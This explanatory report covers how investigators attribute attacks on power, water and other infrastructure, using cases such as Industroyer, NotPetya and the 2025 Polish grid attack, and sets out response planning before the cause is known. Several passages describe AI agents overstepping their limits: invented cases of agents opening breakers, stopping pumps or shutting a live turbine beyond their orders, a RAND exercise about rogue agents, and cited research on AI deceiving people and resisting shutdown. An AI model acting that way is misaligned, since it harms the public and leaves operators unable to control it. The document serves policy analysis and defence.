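# Attribution of Infrastructure Attacks and Why the Cause Still Matters for the Response

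## What counts as an infrastructure attack and what attribution means

Attribution is the work of finding out what caused an incident: which machine or software acted, who operated it, who gave the order, and whether anyone meant harm. The term comes from computer security, where investigators trace intrusions back to the people behind them. Attribution matters more when the incident affects critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without for long: electricity, water, fuel, telecommunications, transport, and the military networks that rely on all of these. A government facing a blackout may suspect a foreign army, a gang, software acting without anyone's instruction, or a worn-out part. If it settles on the wrong cause, which is called misattribution, a response that would otherwise have been sensible can be disastrous.

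Infrastructure systems also depend on one another. RAND, a US research organisation, thinks damage to one will probably harm another. Water pumps need electricity, and the crews who restore electricity need working phones, so a failure may appear some distance from where it began.

Many intrusions cause no disruption. The RAND Forecasting Initiative defined disruption for one of its forecasting questions as a service outage of at least two hours, a forced shutdown, or a financial loss above $1 million. Physical damage is not required. Spying that leaves the service running does not qualify, nor does a precautionary shutdown by defenders. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the distinction between watching a system and impairing it is useful. The Initiative also excludes attacks attributed solely to non-state actors, so a scorer has to determine who was responsible before counting an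 event.

### How a command becomes an outage

A control system is the set of computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The part closest to the equipment is usually a programmable logic controller. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes these controllers as small, rugged computers that energy, water and farming businesses use to control pumps and monitor processes. Many times a second, the controller reads its sensors, runs a stored program, and sets its outputs, which open a valve, start a motor or trip a breaker (the switch that cuts off current).

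Suppose a controller at a waterworks is set to stop a pump when the water in the tank reaches four metres. Anyone who can write to the controller's memory can change that limit to forty, and the pump will then run until the tank overflows or the motor burns out, even though the controller is working as designed. This is why Andrew Costis of the security firm AttackIQ, in ITPro's *An evolution in threat actor capabilities*, distinguishes controllers from office computers. He says an intruder in a business system can expose data, while an intruder in a controller can interfere with the physical process.

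In 2016, the Industroyer malware blacked out Kyiv for an hour by sending commands in the standard protocols of grid equipment, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, human operators had directed an attack on the Ukrainian grid themselves. In 2017, the Triton malware targeted the safety systems that shut down processes at a Saudi petrochemical plant before they become dangerous, and it failed only by luck. On many older control systems, a breaker will open on any well-formed command, whether it comes from an engineer, an intruder or a program with a bug, so the outage looks the same to the public in each case.

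In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), the National Security Agency and four other US agencies described attackers who use AI to write scripts aimed at a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers scan the internet for exposed devices and get in where owners have left default passwords or skipped updates. Their scripts build on a freely available software library that communicates in the controllers' own protocol, and can read and rewrite a controller's memory and its stored program. The scripts also pass for ordinary monitoring tools. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. The agencies judged that the purpose was likely reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They reported no outage, so the activity would not yet meet the forecasters' test. The agencies also did not name a culprit.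 As they described it, AI reduced the skill and time an attacker needs, but people still chose the targets.

### The candidate causes and how they overlap

When infrastructure fails, people often suspect a hostile state first, sometimes with reason. In July 2026 an attack hit the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota and showed indications of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. Criminals and terrorists are the next suspects. A criminal affiliate with no state agency behind it carried out the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier.

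An AI system acting without instruction is the newest possible cause. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out many steps toward a goal with little or no human direction. Harm that such a system does without direction from any person or state is an AI-caused incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls loss of control an urgent policy concern, based on research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown. That research is evidence of how AI systems can behave, but much weaker evidence that one has caused, or soon will cause, a blackout.

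Then there are accidents: a failed part, a bad software update, an operator who types the wrong value.

These causes make a tidy list, but real incidents need not fit it. Three invented cases show the trouble.

A military cyber unit sends an AI agent into a rival's grid with orders to map the network without changing anything. To check whether it controls a substation, the agent opens the breakers, which cuts power to a city. The state's own tool caused the blackout, although no one in that state ordered one.

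An extortion gang rents an AI agent to lock a water company's billing computers. The agent finds a connection from billing to the pumps and stops them too, to put more pressure on the company to pay. The gang wanted money and had not thought about the pumps.

A power company hires a security firm to test its defences with an AI agent. Everyone believes the agent is working on an isolated copy of the control network, but somebody has left a cable connecting the copy to the real network. The agent shuts down a working turbine. The logs look like those of a hostile intrusion because the agent did what an attacker would do, although it was working under a contract to test the defences.

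The first case is the hardest to name. Nayak and colleagues define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that chooses its own targets from a set, and its own actions against them, within limits that a state has authorised and without a human approving each engagement. Such a system is designed to act without its owner choosing each act in advance, so an outage the owner did not want is a foreseeable result of the design, even when it falls outside the orders. The rules of state responsibility determine whether the state must still answer for it.

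### Four questions

"Who did it?" combines several questions, which Lin separates with a story in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. An attack on a US military computer in San Francisco comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George is controlling her machine from a keyboard in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend mentioned that a facility in San Francisco was giving him problems, but nobody at the dinner talked about hacking.

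Lin treats identifying the machine, the person at the keys and the party ultimately responsible as three separate findings, and establishing one does not necessarily establish the next. Tracing an attack to the computer in Greece does not prove that George was typing, since someone may have stolen his password, and proving that he was typing does not show whom he was acting for. A case can be made for Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and Lin thinks choosing between them is partly a political judgement, which cannot be made on technical evidence alone. He also considers a subordinate who does what he believes his leader wants but goes further than the leader intended. Several people then share responsibility, and it is unclear how to divide it. A commander whose AI agent goes further than intended is in much the same position as that leader.

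Whether anyone intended harm is a further question. Lin notes that investigators have usually taken up attribution only after deciding that an incident was foul play. With AI agents in the picture that order is risky, because the signs that suggest foul play can come from a test or an overreaching tool. The four questions are therefore which system acted, who operated it, who ordered it, and whether the harm was intended. Put to the invented cases, they give these answers:

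| Case | Which system acted | Who operated it | Who ordered it | Was the harm intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mapping mission | A military AI agent | A state's cyber unit | A commander ordered the mapping; nobody ordered the outage | No |
| The rented agent | A commercial AI agent | A gang member | The gang ordered extortion | The extortion was; the dry taps were not |
| The faulty test | A security firm's AI agent | The firm's engineers | The power company itself | No |

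Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, offer a more formal version with three levels for operations by states. Technical attribution requires forensic evidence that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. Operational attribution requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Command attribution requires that the commander who authorised the operation knew, or should have known, what category of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use. They write the three findings as a triple, (technical, operational, command), and a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another.

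NotPetya shows how the evidence can differ between levels. This self-spreading program began in Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. In 2020 the US Justice Department indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The evidence included disk-wiping code reused from earlier operations and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Malik and colleagues count the technical level as resolved but mark the other two as undocumented, because no public record shows who authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine. Similarly, there is strong technical evidence that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet, the program that targeted Iran's uranium centrifuges, but no public record of the authorisation. For Volt Typhoon, a campaign of hidden access to US infrastructure that US agencies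 attributed to China, even the technical evidence is weak, because the intruders' methods left few identifying traces.

Operational attribution requires an authorisation record, so even an indictment of six officers falls short of it. "Undocumented" describes only what outsiders can see, and a government with a source inside the other side's headquarters may know more. The framework assumes a state actor, so it helps little with the gang or the faulty test. Even attribution at the command level does not establish intent, because a commander who "should have known" may have been careless and wanted no harm.

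People easily skip levels of attribution. The agencies that issued the August warning named nobody, but Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* opened by reporting a warning about Iranian hackers. Further down, it acknowledged that the agencies had not specified an origin. Suspected Iranian attacks on water systems the month before gave some reason for the suspicion, but it was still an inference from one incident to another.

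### What analysts mean by confidence

Analysts rarely answer any of the four questions with a flat yes. In US intelligence work they express doubt in two ways, one of which is to state how likely a judgment is to be true. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives each expression of likelihood a range. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. The agencies used "likely" in their judgment about the purpose of the Siemens scripts, which on this scale leaves at least a one-in-five chance that the purpose was something else.

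An attribution judgement also has a confidence level, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind it. The security firm Sophos defines high confidence as good, consistent reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps, few assumptions and little sign of deception, though this does not mean certainty. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence generally means the evidence is thin, fragmentary or doubtful.

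ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A finding should read something like "Country X's cyber unit very likely operated the server. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because both of our sources could have been deceived." The two are still connected. A paper from the US National Intelligence University gives "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence" as an example of nonsense, since nobody with poor evidence should be that sure.

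NIU found that most agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but disagreed on the criteria for them, so "moderate confidence" from two agencies may not mean the same thing. All gave most weight to the quality of sources, but only some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* points out that intelligence assessments do not use the courts' standard of proof, so even high confidence is not equivalent to a court verdict. A leader who hears "high confidence" should ask which of the four questions it applies to, because analysts can be very sure of the malware and have almost no evidence of who ordered its use.

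### Why the cause might matter at all

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran on this problem in 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior committee that advises the US president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was behind it. If China had done it, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw these options as mutually exclusive, since a country can hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. Players also wanted a way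 to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional.

The exercises show what such people would want to know in a crisis. They are weak evidence about which response would work, and the designers built the scenario around loss of control. But the players also found steps they would take whatever the cause, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications or isolating data centres that might be compromised. RAND calls these no-regret responses. The August warning gives similar advice. Patching a controller and taking it off the internet makes sense no matter who wrote the scripts. This raises the question of why the cause matters.

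## What can be done before the cause is known

A cause-agnostic measure is a protective step worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be, such as moving a hospital onto its own generator. A step qualifies if it would leave people better off than doing nothing under every candidate cause, which rules out bombing a foreign server farm. A government can take a cause-agnostic step before investigators identify the cause, because their findings would not reverse the decision.

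The test compares each step with doing nothing, so it cannot rank two good steps that compete for the same money. It also assumes that the step is available. A large transformer ordered during a blackout will not arrive within days, so most of these measures depend on somebody having paid for them years earlier.

### How the main measures work

In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partners including the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed advice on disconnecting vital control systems from all other networks. The Centre distinguishes separation from isolation. Separation means that the control network shares no switches, routers or computers with the office network, and that nobody can operate the backup generators from the office side. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the control network and keep the service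 running. Without separation, isolation may itself cause an outage. For example, if the computers that run the pumps rely on a server at head office to check passwords or set their clocks, cutting the link to head office may stop the pumps.

To prepare, the operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. It then asks its most important customers, such as military bases, how many megawatts or gallons they need each day. Next it maps every connection into the systems it identified, including those equipment vendors use for remote repairs, and builds points where staff can break each connection. Finally it decides what will trigger each cut. The Centre's example is a fictitious transmission company with a five-stage plan. The company first shuts out remote workers, then shuts out on-site staff who log in from outside the control network, and then cuts every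 link between the business and control networks. Next it cuts the less important links to other control networks, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. The early stages cause little disruption, so the company can take them on a slight suspicion.

A disconnected network receives no outside commands, whether they come from a foreign army, a gang, an AI agent or a vendor's faulty update. Disconnection does not stop a malicious program or fix a bug that is already on the controller. It also has drawbacks that grow with time. The Centre warns that isolated systems fall behind on security patches, that outsiders can see less of what is happening in them, and that staff carry data in on removable media, which may be infected.

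Isolation also forces staff to return to manual operation, because the automatic messages between systems stop. After the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Current guidance covers much longer periods. The Australian target is to run essential services for three months with no outside connection, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. CISA has asked US operators to prepare for "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported, and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual control in case isolation fails. A network that a few people can run from a control room needs many more when its valves are worked by hand. The Australian Centre also expects operators to compete for the same fuel, chemicals, repair firms and incident responders in a crisis, so a plan that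 works for one utility may fail when many utilities need the same help and supplies at once.

Spare equipment is useful after a storm, a bombing or a command that burned out a motor. Large power transformers are the hardest items to replace, because manufacturers build them to order, they can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and delivery can take a year or more. Controllers are easier to stock, but a new one will not work until someone loads its program, so the operator needs a clean copy stored offline. If an intruder altered the program before the last backup, restoring that backup also restores the alteration. If the fault is in the design, a spare of the same design has it too. A repair crew therefore needs to know which part failed and how, but not who ordered an attack.

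The procedure for restarting a dead grid, which engineers call a black start, is much the same after a hurricane or an attack. It is slow because most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can start. Operators begin with a few stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a diesel engine or batteries attached, and use their power to start bigger stations. Then they reconnect customers a block at a time, keeping supply and demand closely matched, since a large mismatch shifts the grid's frequency and causes protective equipment to shut the generators down again. Each block draws more power than normal at first because its heaters and refrigerators all switch on at once. When several of these small grids are stable, operators synchronize and join them. After an attack, an intruder who still controls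 a breaker can collapse the new grid while engineers are rebuilding it, so engineers who suspect an intruder may put people at the substations and disable remote control.

All of this work depends on communication, and telephone networks need electricity. In its October 2026 strategy, CISA plans to expand priority telephone service over 5G and 6G networks and commercial satellites, and to invest in encrypted systems for emergency communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. Priority service puts officials' calls first when a network is congested, but it doesn't help if the network is down. Satellites and radio can be used then, as long as they do not depend on the same ground equipment.

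### All-hazards planning and the split between asset and threat response

Emergency planners have long used the all-hazards approach to deal with unknown causes. The main US guide to it is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021). A town writes one base plan and adds annexes for functions that almost any disaster requires, such as warning the public or running shelters. It then adds separate annexes for particular hazards, including floods, terrorism, cyber incidents and power outages.

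An unexplained blackout does not fit neatly into FEMA's scheme, which puts power outages under technological hazards and cyber incidents under human-caused ones. A town that does not know the cause therefore has to use both annexes. This does little harm, because FEMA treats plans as flexible guides rather than scripts. Preparations for different causes also overlap, which helps when money is short. When CISA launched its isolation and recovery programme in May 2026, it said the same preparations would help with natural disasters, communications outages and routine failures (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

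Presidential Policy Directive 41 set out in 2016 how US government agencies divide the work of responding to cyber incidents, and the first National Cyber Incident Response Plan followed the same year. Asset response means helping the victim find the weakness, limit the damage and restore service. Threat response means pursuing the attacker, which includes collecting evidence, attributing the attack and disrupting the attacker. Asset response can begin before the attacker is identified, just as a fire brigade puts out a suspicious fire without waiting for detectives to find out who started it.

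CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a December 2024 draft that, according to its cover note, does not represent the government's final position. Public comment closed in February 2025, and the draft was still the latest version when Matthews described it in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* in November 2026. Under the draft, the FBI leads the investigation and counters the threat, CISA gives victims technical help, intelligence officials study the threat, and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group coordinates the federal agencies. The draft also has a severity scale from zero (white) to five (black), where black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Because the scale measures consequences, officials can rate an incident before they have a suspect.

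The division works less well when there may be no attacker. If a part wore out, the FBI has nobody to pursue. If an AI system caused the incident, investigators might find a developer or customer who intended no harm, while the system itself was still running somewhere. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the standard US guidance on responding to computer incidents, has begun to address the problem, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (November 2026). It is considering guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It also plans voluntary principles for cases where a highly capable agent goes outside its task during training or testing, similar to the faulty test of a power company's defences described earlier. Participants at the institute's workshop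 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which favours measures already in place when a failure starts.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The RAND exercise gave this kind of decision to people who might have to make it. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours and required no preparation, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

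| Run | Current or former senior officials ("principals") | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts. So when Smith and colleagues report that something happened in all four runs, they are describing quite different groups.

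In the first turn, players learned of the cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to consider shutting down digital systems and taking military action against the suspected states. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. Nobody knew their goals, and they did not communicate.

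The steps players would take regardless of the cause included the hardening and isolation mentioned earlier, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. For the decisive steps, they still had to choose between confronting China over Taiwan and seeking its help against a rogue agent, because they thought they could not do both.

The players' other requests make that choice look a little less stark. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and in every run they also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue agent. Rivals can warn each other off while keeping a direct link open, as Washington and Moscow did with a teletype hotline for much of the Cold War. A quiet warning against opportunism makes sense under every cause in the scenario, whereas mobilising to strike first does not and would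 probably end any chance of deep cooperation.

The no-regret label also needs some care, because the players agreed on these steps without knowing what harm they might do. In every run they questioned whether the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They also asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, and had no answer. Isolating a data centre, for example, may also disable hospital records, or the AI tools that some players in every run expected the defenders to need.

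The players' response to uncertainty is perhaps more worrying. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. One might have expected people who did not know the cause to wait. Good backup systems would reduce this pressure on a government, because the next attack would do less harm. This seems to me a stronger argument for resilience than anything on the players' list.

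An exercise like this can show how informed people break a problem down and what they ask for when they are short of time, but not how likely the scenario is or whether any of the steps would work. All the players were on the American side, so no one responded to their moves on China's behalf. The designers adjusted the scenario and the options between runs, and RAND's analysts picked out the main themes from written notes. Because the second turn always revealed rogue agents, any player who had wanted to confront China in the first turn would inevitably look hasty. A version in which China turned out to be responsible might have led to the opposite lesson about waiting. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with rapid attribution available, or with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs would give some idea of how much each helps.

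### Does hardening ignore the cause?

Some hardening does not depend on the cause of a failure. Power grid operators, for example, already follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, whether lightning or a saboteur causes it. Suppose two lines feed a city and each can carry 100 megawatts. If they carry 60 each and one fails, all 120 megawatts shift to the other, which overloads and trips. To satisfy the rule, the operator has to keep the total at 100 or below, or have another source ready.

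The difference appears when two components fail together. A hypothetical grid has ten lines, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given period. The grid can lose any one line, or any two lines except one critical pair, without blacking out the city. The chance that both lines of the critical pair fail in the same period is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Exactly two lines will fail together about once in 240 periods, but 44 of the 45 possible pairs are harmless.

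An attacker who can open any two breakers will pick the critical pair 1 time in 45 if they know nothing about the grid, and every time if they have studied it. If an attacker who has studied the grid succeeds even once in 1,000 periods, that attacker is ten times as likely as chance to open the pair.

Each of the following protections may be worth having, but which the operator should buy first depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Trimming trees might halve each line's failure rate, which would cut accidental loss of the critical pair to once in 40,000 periods, but it would not stop an attacker. A physical interlock that prevents remote commands from opening both breakers would block the attacker, though trees could still bring down the lines. A third line that can carry the load alone would help more against accidents than against an attack. All three lines would fail by chance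 only once in a million periods, while an attacker would need to open just one more breaker.

Failures in real accidents are less independent than the example assumes. One storm can bring down two lines on the same towers, and one bad update can disable every controller of the same model. This makes accidents more like attacks, though a difference remains. AI agents also make the difference less clear. An agent that opens breakers to see what they control may choose them for their effect, as an attacker would, without anyone intending harm, and the interlock would stop it too.

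CISA's October 2026 strategy calls for deprioritising "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. The agency wants to use intelligence to guide its defences and to concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm. These aims can be pursued separately. An operator can find the critical pair without knowing anything about its enemies, because the city loses power no matter who opens the breakers. Intelligence about enemies helps the operator decide how much to spend on guarding the pair.

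Even patching carries some risk. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations must choose between patching at machine speed, which may break essential systems, and waiting, which leaves them exposed to attackers with AI. An operator who installs an untested patch on every controller at once could cause the blackout the patch was meant to prevent.

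### When recovery destroys evidence

Protective steps can also make it harder to learn the cause later. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of an intruder's program or the password the intruder used. Rebuilding the machine from a backup overwrites its disk. Disconnecting the network ends the intruder's session, so investigators can no longer watch where the commands come from. As Matthews notes, CISA warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, failed communications and lost forensic evidence.

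When an AI agent is involved, much of the evidence may be outside the victim's building. Investigators would want the agent's instructions, the record of each tool it used, and the exact version of the model, but some of this may be held only by the company that runs the model. If that company stops the agent and deletes its temporary files, it may become impossible to tell whether the agent was following an order or malfunctioning. MeriTalk reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, including what to keep as forensic evidence.

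Asset response and threat response therefore conflict, and under the 2016 directive, agencies are to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal operations. If nobody is in danger, a technician can copy the memory, then the disk and logs, before wiping the machine. Installing a spare controller and storing the old one untouched is even better. If a tank is about to overflow into a chemical store, the technician should cut the connection at once and record the time.

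## How investigators establish the cause, and what AI agents change

Investigators start with whatever evidence survived the repair of the affected systems. They compare it with evidence from earlier attacks, and they group intrusions that share tools, servers or habits into a threat cluster. A cluster usually has one or more names long before anyone can tie it to a government. To attribute an attack to a state, investigators therefore have to link the incident to a cluster and then link the cluster to a government agency. Different people may take these two steps, years apart and with different evidence.

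An attack on Polish energy sites at the end of 2025 is a good case to follow, because several teams investigated it, published their reasoning and disagreed.

### What the attackers hit in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers only destroyed things and asked for no ransom.

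At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that let grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely. The sites lost contact with the operators but kept generating power, and CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heating plant, intruders stole information for months and then released a wiper, a program that destroys data, but security software blocked it.

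### The kinds of evidence, and how easily attackers fake them

Analysts usually begin by comparing the malicious program with older samples, looking for shared code, unusual methods and mistakes. ESET, the security firm whose software blocked DynoWiper, the wiper used in Poland, found that it works much like ZOV, a wiper used in Ukraine. Both programs skip a list of folders, and both overwrite small files completely and large ones only in places. ESET attributes ZOV with high confidence to Sandworm, a cluster that Western governments identify with a unit of Russia's GRU. DynoWiper's list includes "program files(x86)", which lacks a space that the real folder name has. ZOV's list has the correct name, and the same mistake in both programs would have been stronger evidence of a link.

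Copying code is easy because old samples circulate among researchers and criminals. The best-known example is Olympic Destroyer, a program that knocked out Wi-Fi, ticketing and the official website as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Its makers had planted evidence to make the attack look like someone else's work, a tactic known as a false flag. Researchers soon found resemblances to both North Korean and Chinese malware. An especially good clue seemed to be the hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in each program they build, which matched the one in a North Korean wiper. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that somebody had pasted the record in, because it belonged to tools from the 1990s and the code needed a later version. The US indictment of six GRU officers over NotPetya also covers the Olympic attack.

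The forgers failed because one false detail did not match the rest of the program. They still caused about a month of confusion, and a government in a crisis may have less time than that. We can't know how many false flags have succeeded, because those would have gone undetected.

Evidence from servers is harder to fake, provided analysts look at more than the IP address. In Poland the attackers came through an anonymity network, hijacked servers and hijacked routers, so the address in a victim's log often belonged to someone else they had hacked. A children's programming school in Vladivostok was using one of the servers, and ESET thinks the attackers had probably hijacked that server. An analyst who looked only at the address might have taken the school's location as proof that Russia was responsible.

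CERT Polska instead studied the whole collection of hijacked devices. It used commercial records of traffic between networks to find more devices with almost identical characteristics, then compared their communication patterns to published descriptions of known groups. An imitator would have to take over the same devices or copy the arrangement in detail, which skilled intelligence services can do. In 2019, British and US agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' servers and used them for its own spying.

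An intruder's work habits include their hours, their preferred tools and the order in which they do things. The early intruders at the heating plant kept mostly to standard business hours. Whoever released the wiper tried to spread it through the system that sends settings to every computer on the company's network, which ESET recognises as Sandworm's usual method. Such habits lose value as evidence once they become public. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps an open catalogue of the techniques that known groups use, and anyone who wants to pass for one of those groups can look up its techniques.

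CERT Polska warns that attackers can easily forge the build date inside a program, because their own computer writes it. DynoWiper's dates fit the events. ESET found that the attackers built one version three days before the attack and, when it failed on the 29th, rebuilt it twice that afternoon. Times recorded on machines that the attacker never controlled, such as a telephone company's, are more reliable. The choice of a freezing week before New Year fits an enemy who wanted people to suffer, but someone framing that enemy could have chosen the same week.

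Motive has the same weakness. ESET supports its finding by noting that Sandworm often attacks energy companies and has spied on Polish ones for a decade. It also says that no other recently active group that it knows of has used wipers in the European Union. Someone who wanted to frame Sandworm would pick a Polish energy company for those same reasons. Motive can shorten a list of suspects, but it misleads investigators when nobody meant any harm.

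The remaining kind of evidence is secret intelligence, which comes from intercepted messages, informers, or access to the attackers' computers. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in their building. Evidence like this is very hard to fake and can show who gave the orders, which code and servers almost never do. But a government that publishes it may lose the source, so outsiders usually hear only the conclusion and have to trust that the evidence supports it.

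### FSB or GRU?

The teams that examined the Polish attack reached different conclusions, partly because they relied on different kinds of evidence.

| Investigator | Main evidence | Cluster named | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska | Hijacked servers and routers | Static Tundra, which the FBI ties to the FSB | None |
| ESET | The wiper and how it spread | Sandworm, part of the GRU | Medium, for the wiper only |
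| Dragos | Its own work at an affected organisation | ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate |

CERT Polska found that the devices behind the attack largely matched those of a cluster that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. In August 2025 the FBI had linked this cluster to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, according to VOI's *Poland accuses Russian intelligence of orchestrating cyber attack in late December*. Static Tundra has long been interested in energy companies, but nobody had publicly accused it of destroying anything before. CERT Polska also saw the similarity between DynoWiper and Sandworm's tools, but judged it too weak for an attribution and could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

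ESET gave a reason to doubt its attribution of the December attack to Sandworm. Sandworm had usually hidden its past attacks on Polish companies by only spying or by disguising the destruction as ransomware, and in December the attackers did neither. ESET also could not see how the attackers first got in, so it allowed that another group might have done the early work. In Ukraine in 2025, it had seen a group called UAC-0099 break into organisations and pass the access to Sandworm.

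*Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial control systems, offers some support for ESET's view. It attributes the attack to ELECTRUM, which shares features with Sandworm (The Hacker News, 2026), though the two firms define their clusters differently.

A handover would reconcile these findings if the FSB gained access and then passed it to the GRU's Sandworm group, which deployed the wiper. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because CERT Polska found that the connections used to deploy the wiper also ran through the FSB-linked devices. Sandworm would therefore have had to borrow those devices as well as the access. Two Russian services could have arranged that, but a single service that modeled its new wiper on an old one could also explain the findings.

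Politicians assigned blame before the analysts agreed. On 15 January 2026, two weeks before CERT Polska published its report, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said he had no doubt who was ultimately responsible and blamed groups linked to the Russian "special services" (Insurance Journal, *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties*, 2026). That phrase covers both the FSB and the GRU. Six months later, the United Kingdom and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 and imposed their first joint cyber sanctions (The Record, *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*). Russia has consistently denied such activity.

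The sanctions do not settle the analysts' dispute. Ormiston (2026) reported that the EU listed nine people and four entities and Britain added 24 names, but the sanctions responded to a much wider campaign. According to ComplexDiscovery, ten of the British names belonged to a Russian influence operation, and one of the EU's nine people was a GRU officer listed under a separate set of rules. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* noted that Centre 16 itself was missing from the EU's list. It reports that Western officials also hold Centre 16 responsible for Turla, the group that once worked from Iranian servers. The governments may well have had intelligence that CERT Polska and ESET lacked.

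The disagreement over which Russian agency was responsible matters for measures aimed at particular people, such as an indictment or a travel ban, which would target the wrong officers if the finding were wrong. It also matters to anyone planning to disable the attackers' servers, and to defenders deciding whose traces to search for first. A power company would change its passwords either way, and a government could still protest to Moscow or punish Russia as a state, because both agencies belong to the Russian state.

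Attribution also affects how a government assesses the threat. If the GRU did it, an agency already known for sabotage has extended its attacks further into the European Union. If the FSB did it, a unit known for quiet spying has taken up sabotage, which makes any access it gained earlier to Western energy companies more dangerous.

### The second heating plant

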